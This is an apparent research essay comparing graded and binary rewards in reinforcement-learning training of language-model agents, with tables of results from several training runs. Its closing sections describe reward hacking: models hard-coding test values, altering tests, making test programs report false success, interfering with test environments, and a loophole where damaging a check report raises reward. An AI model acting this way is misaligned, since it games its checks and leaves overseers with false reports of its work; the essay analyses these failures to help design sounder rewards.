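Yang and colleagues calculated the reward by dividing the number of checks passed by 20, and kept that divisor throughout training. An agent that passes 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, and one that passes 2 of 4 earns 0.1. If the reward were the share of checks passed, both would earn 0.5. The researchers preferred the count because they had designed harder tasks to have more checks, with each check representing roughly the same amount of work. The median task has 4 checks, and about 90% of tasks have at most 20. Some have around 35, so the reward can exceed 1.

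Yang and colleagues call this a dense process reward, but the agent receives only one score, at the end of the attempt, so the reward is as delayed as a binary one. It also jumps by 0.05 with every additional check. Its advantage is that it distinguishes between incomplete attempts. Yang and colleagues trained with PPO, using one attempt per task and a learned critic to predict the final score.

The table gives success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks that the researchers kept out of training. Only complete solutions count as successes.

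| Reward | Training tasks | Starting model | Success before | Best success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 14,601 tasks from a public collection | Base model | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Count of checks | 37,484 generated tasks | After supervised training | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Count of checks | 15,000 selected tasks | After supervised training | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The two runs with the graded reward improved by 10.5 and 14.6 points, and the binary run improved by 3.4. However, the binary run also differed in its tasks, its starting model and its critic. The public tasks provided only an overall success or failure result, so Yang and colleagues couldn't have used the graded reward on them.

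The critic alone might account for much of the difference. In the binary run it started untrained, and for 30 of the 58 recorded steps its predictions were so poor that subtracting them made the updates noisier. The critic in the final run had already trained on other attempts and never had this problem. The final run also used routing replay, which ensures that training updates the same parts of the network that produced each token. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a binary run with the same tasks, starting model and routing to isolate the reward's contribution.

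They also tried the graded reward with GRPO on the 15,000 selected tasks. Success was 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the PPO run had reached 56.2% after 10, so a graded reward was not enough for fast learning. Attempts can still tie, because a task with four checks has only five possible scores. GRPO also has to attempt each task several times, so each batch covers fewer tasks. But 20 steps is a short trial, and GRPO might have improved later.

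The graded reward rose earlier in training than the rate of complete success. The average reward climbed from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then stayed between 0.34 and 0.36. Success on the benchmark was still around 56% at step 50, and most of the rise to 64% came later. Part of this difference may be noise, since one task is worth 1.1 percentage points and repeated evaluations of the same model varied by about two points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent was changing which checks it passed while the total stayed about the same.

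Most of the improvement over the supervised model was on medium-difficulty tasks, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%. Partial credit therefore seems to have helped least on the tasks where complete success was rarest, although the benchmark has too few hard tasks for a precise comparison.

Other developers of software agents, including those behind *SWE-Master* and the self-play project *SWE-RL*, have kept the binary reward.

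### Verma's cliff and the runs behind it

Verma, who recommends replacing binary rewards with smooth ones, also describes many training runs with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The explanation that discontinuity causes sparse gradients came from this experience, and we can use the runs to test it.

| Run | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, on a task the model never solved | Binary | Reward of 0 for 156 steps |
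| Counting objects in images | Exact count required | Success rose from about 78% to 100% in about 127 steps |
| Competition mathematics, 32 billion parameters | Binary | No signal in about 70% of steps, steady learning in the others |
| Mathematics, 30 billion parameters | +1 or −1 | Success rose from 1.2% to 29.7% in 20 steps |
| Search agent, 4 billion parameters | Graded | Reward stayed near 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% |
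| Software repair, 14 billion parameters | Graded | Training was stable for 146 steps, but the model learned to fix no more bugs |

Four models were trained with all-or-nothing rewards that were equally discontinuous, and three of them learned. The fourth never succeeded, and Verma got that project to progress by starting with an easier task.

The 30-billion-parameter run is especially hard to reconcile with the cliff explanation because it started with a success rate of 1.2%. Verma's figures imply that its reward was binary. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a success rate of 29.7% gives an average reward of 2 × 0.297 − 1 = −0.406, the value Verma reports. An earlier GRPO run on the same model had collapsed by step 10. The successful run used GSPO, a variant that compares the old and new policies' probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens. Another GRPO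 run lasted 50 steps without collapsing, so the choice of algorithm may not fully explain the collapse.

The software repair project shows why graded rewards can fail. Its first version used a binary reward for passing the tests, and the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens within about 30 steps. Verma stabilised the next version by limiting how the policy could change. A later version added points for actions such as running commands, producing output and editing files. These points gave failed attempts different scores, so GRPO could learn from them. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward ended slightly lower than it was near the start. Verma concludes that the points rewarded activity instead of repair.

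When every attempt in a group fails, a binary success reward gives them all the same score. A reward that increases in discrete steps can break these ties as well as a smooth reward can.

Verma makes a more specific claim for smoothness in the search agent project. The agent's reward combined F1, a measure of how many words its answer shares with the correct one, with points for good search behaviour. The agent learned to collect the behaviour points while its answers got worse. Verma's remedy was to multiply those points by

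g = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

An answer with no correct words gets a multiplier of g = 0, so good search behaviour adds no reward. The multiplier is 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 at F1 = 1. Verma argues that a multiplier that switched abruptly from 0 to 1 would make training unstable. However, GRPO never differentiates the reward, and none of the four completed tests of the reward's structure compared a smooth multiplier with an abrupt one. Training without any multiplier gave worse results, which supports making the behaviour points depend on correctness but doesn't show that the multiplier must be smooth. Training on F1 alone collapsed after about 600 steps, even though F1 is a graded reward.

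### How agents exploit graded and binary rewards

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known early example of reward hacking, by an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People play it to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average. As with the bicycle that rode in circles, the agent could collect rewards for progress indefinitely.

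Graded rewards for language-model agents have caused similar problems. Yang and colleagues saw attempts by a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model keep getting longer as the agent tried to pass more checks. After they tried one penalty on length, attempts grew beyond 50 turns. They found no such runaway growth in the 122-billion-parameter model, although it used about three times as many turns on the benchmark as the supervised model it started from.

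Agents can exploit binary rewards in a different way, by satisfying the verifier without doing the task. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) that the model sometimes hard-coded the values needed to pass the tests, or changed the tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to make the test program report success without a working solution. Verma also found that the software repair agent had tried commands that could have interfered with its test environment.

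Flawed tasks and verifiers appear to be common. When Yang and colleagues had a language model audit 15,000 generated tasks, it accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and marked the rest as borderline. It rejected tasks for reasons including leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution and checks too weak to confirm that the agent had reached the goal. Some tasks had a hidden requirement that would make the verifier fail correct work. The researchers repaired many of the instructions and audited the tasks again, but the verifier still ran in an environment that the agent controlled, with nothing to detect tampering during the run.

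A graded reward built from the same checks has the same flaws, and it can reinforce cheating earlier in training, long before the agent can finish the task. Suppose a task has ten checks and the agent can fake one of them. If it honestly passes only two, faking a third earns nothing under a binary reward but adds 0.1 to a reward equal to the share of checks passed.

The binary reward gives an agent a stronger incentive to fake a check when it is close to finishing. If the agent honestly passes nine of ten checks, faking the tenth raises the binary reward from 0 to 1, but raises a reward equal to the share of checks passed only from 0.9 to 1. GRPO's normalisation removes this difference. If all eight attempts in a group honestly pass nine checks and one also fakes the tenth, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65 under either reward.

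Even with perfect checks, an agent can earn more from partial credit than from occasional success, as in the ten-test example above. An earlier version of the T1 reward limited this risk by giving 1 for success and at most 0.4 for failure. The final version doesn't cap the reward for failure or add a bonus for finishing, so an agent that passes 19 of 20 checks earns 0.95.

The graded and binary parts of the final version are also inconsistent. If the report of individual checks is missing or unreadable, the agent receives the binary reward instead. Solving a task with four checks earns 0.2 with a readable report and 1 without one. An agent could therefore increase its reward fivefold by damaging the report after solving the task.
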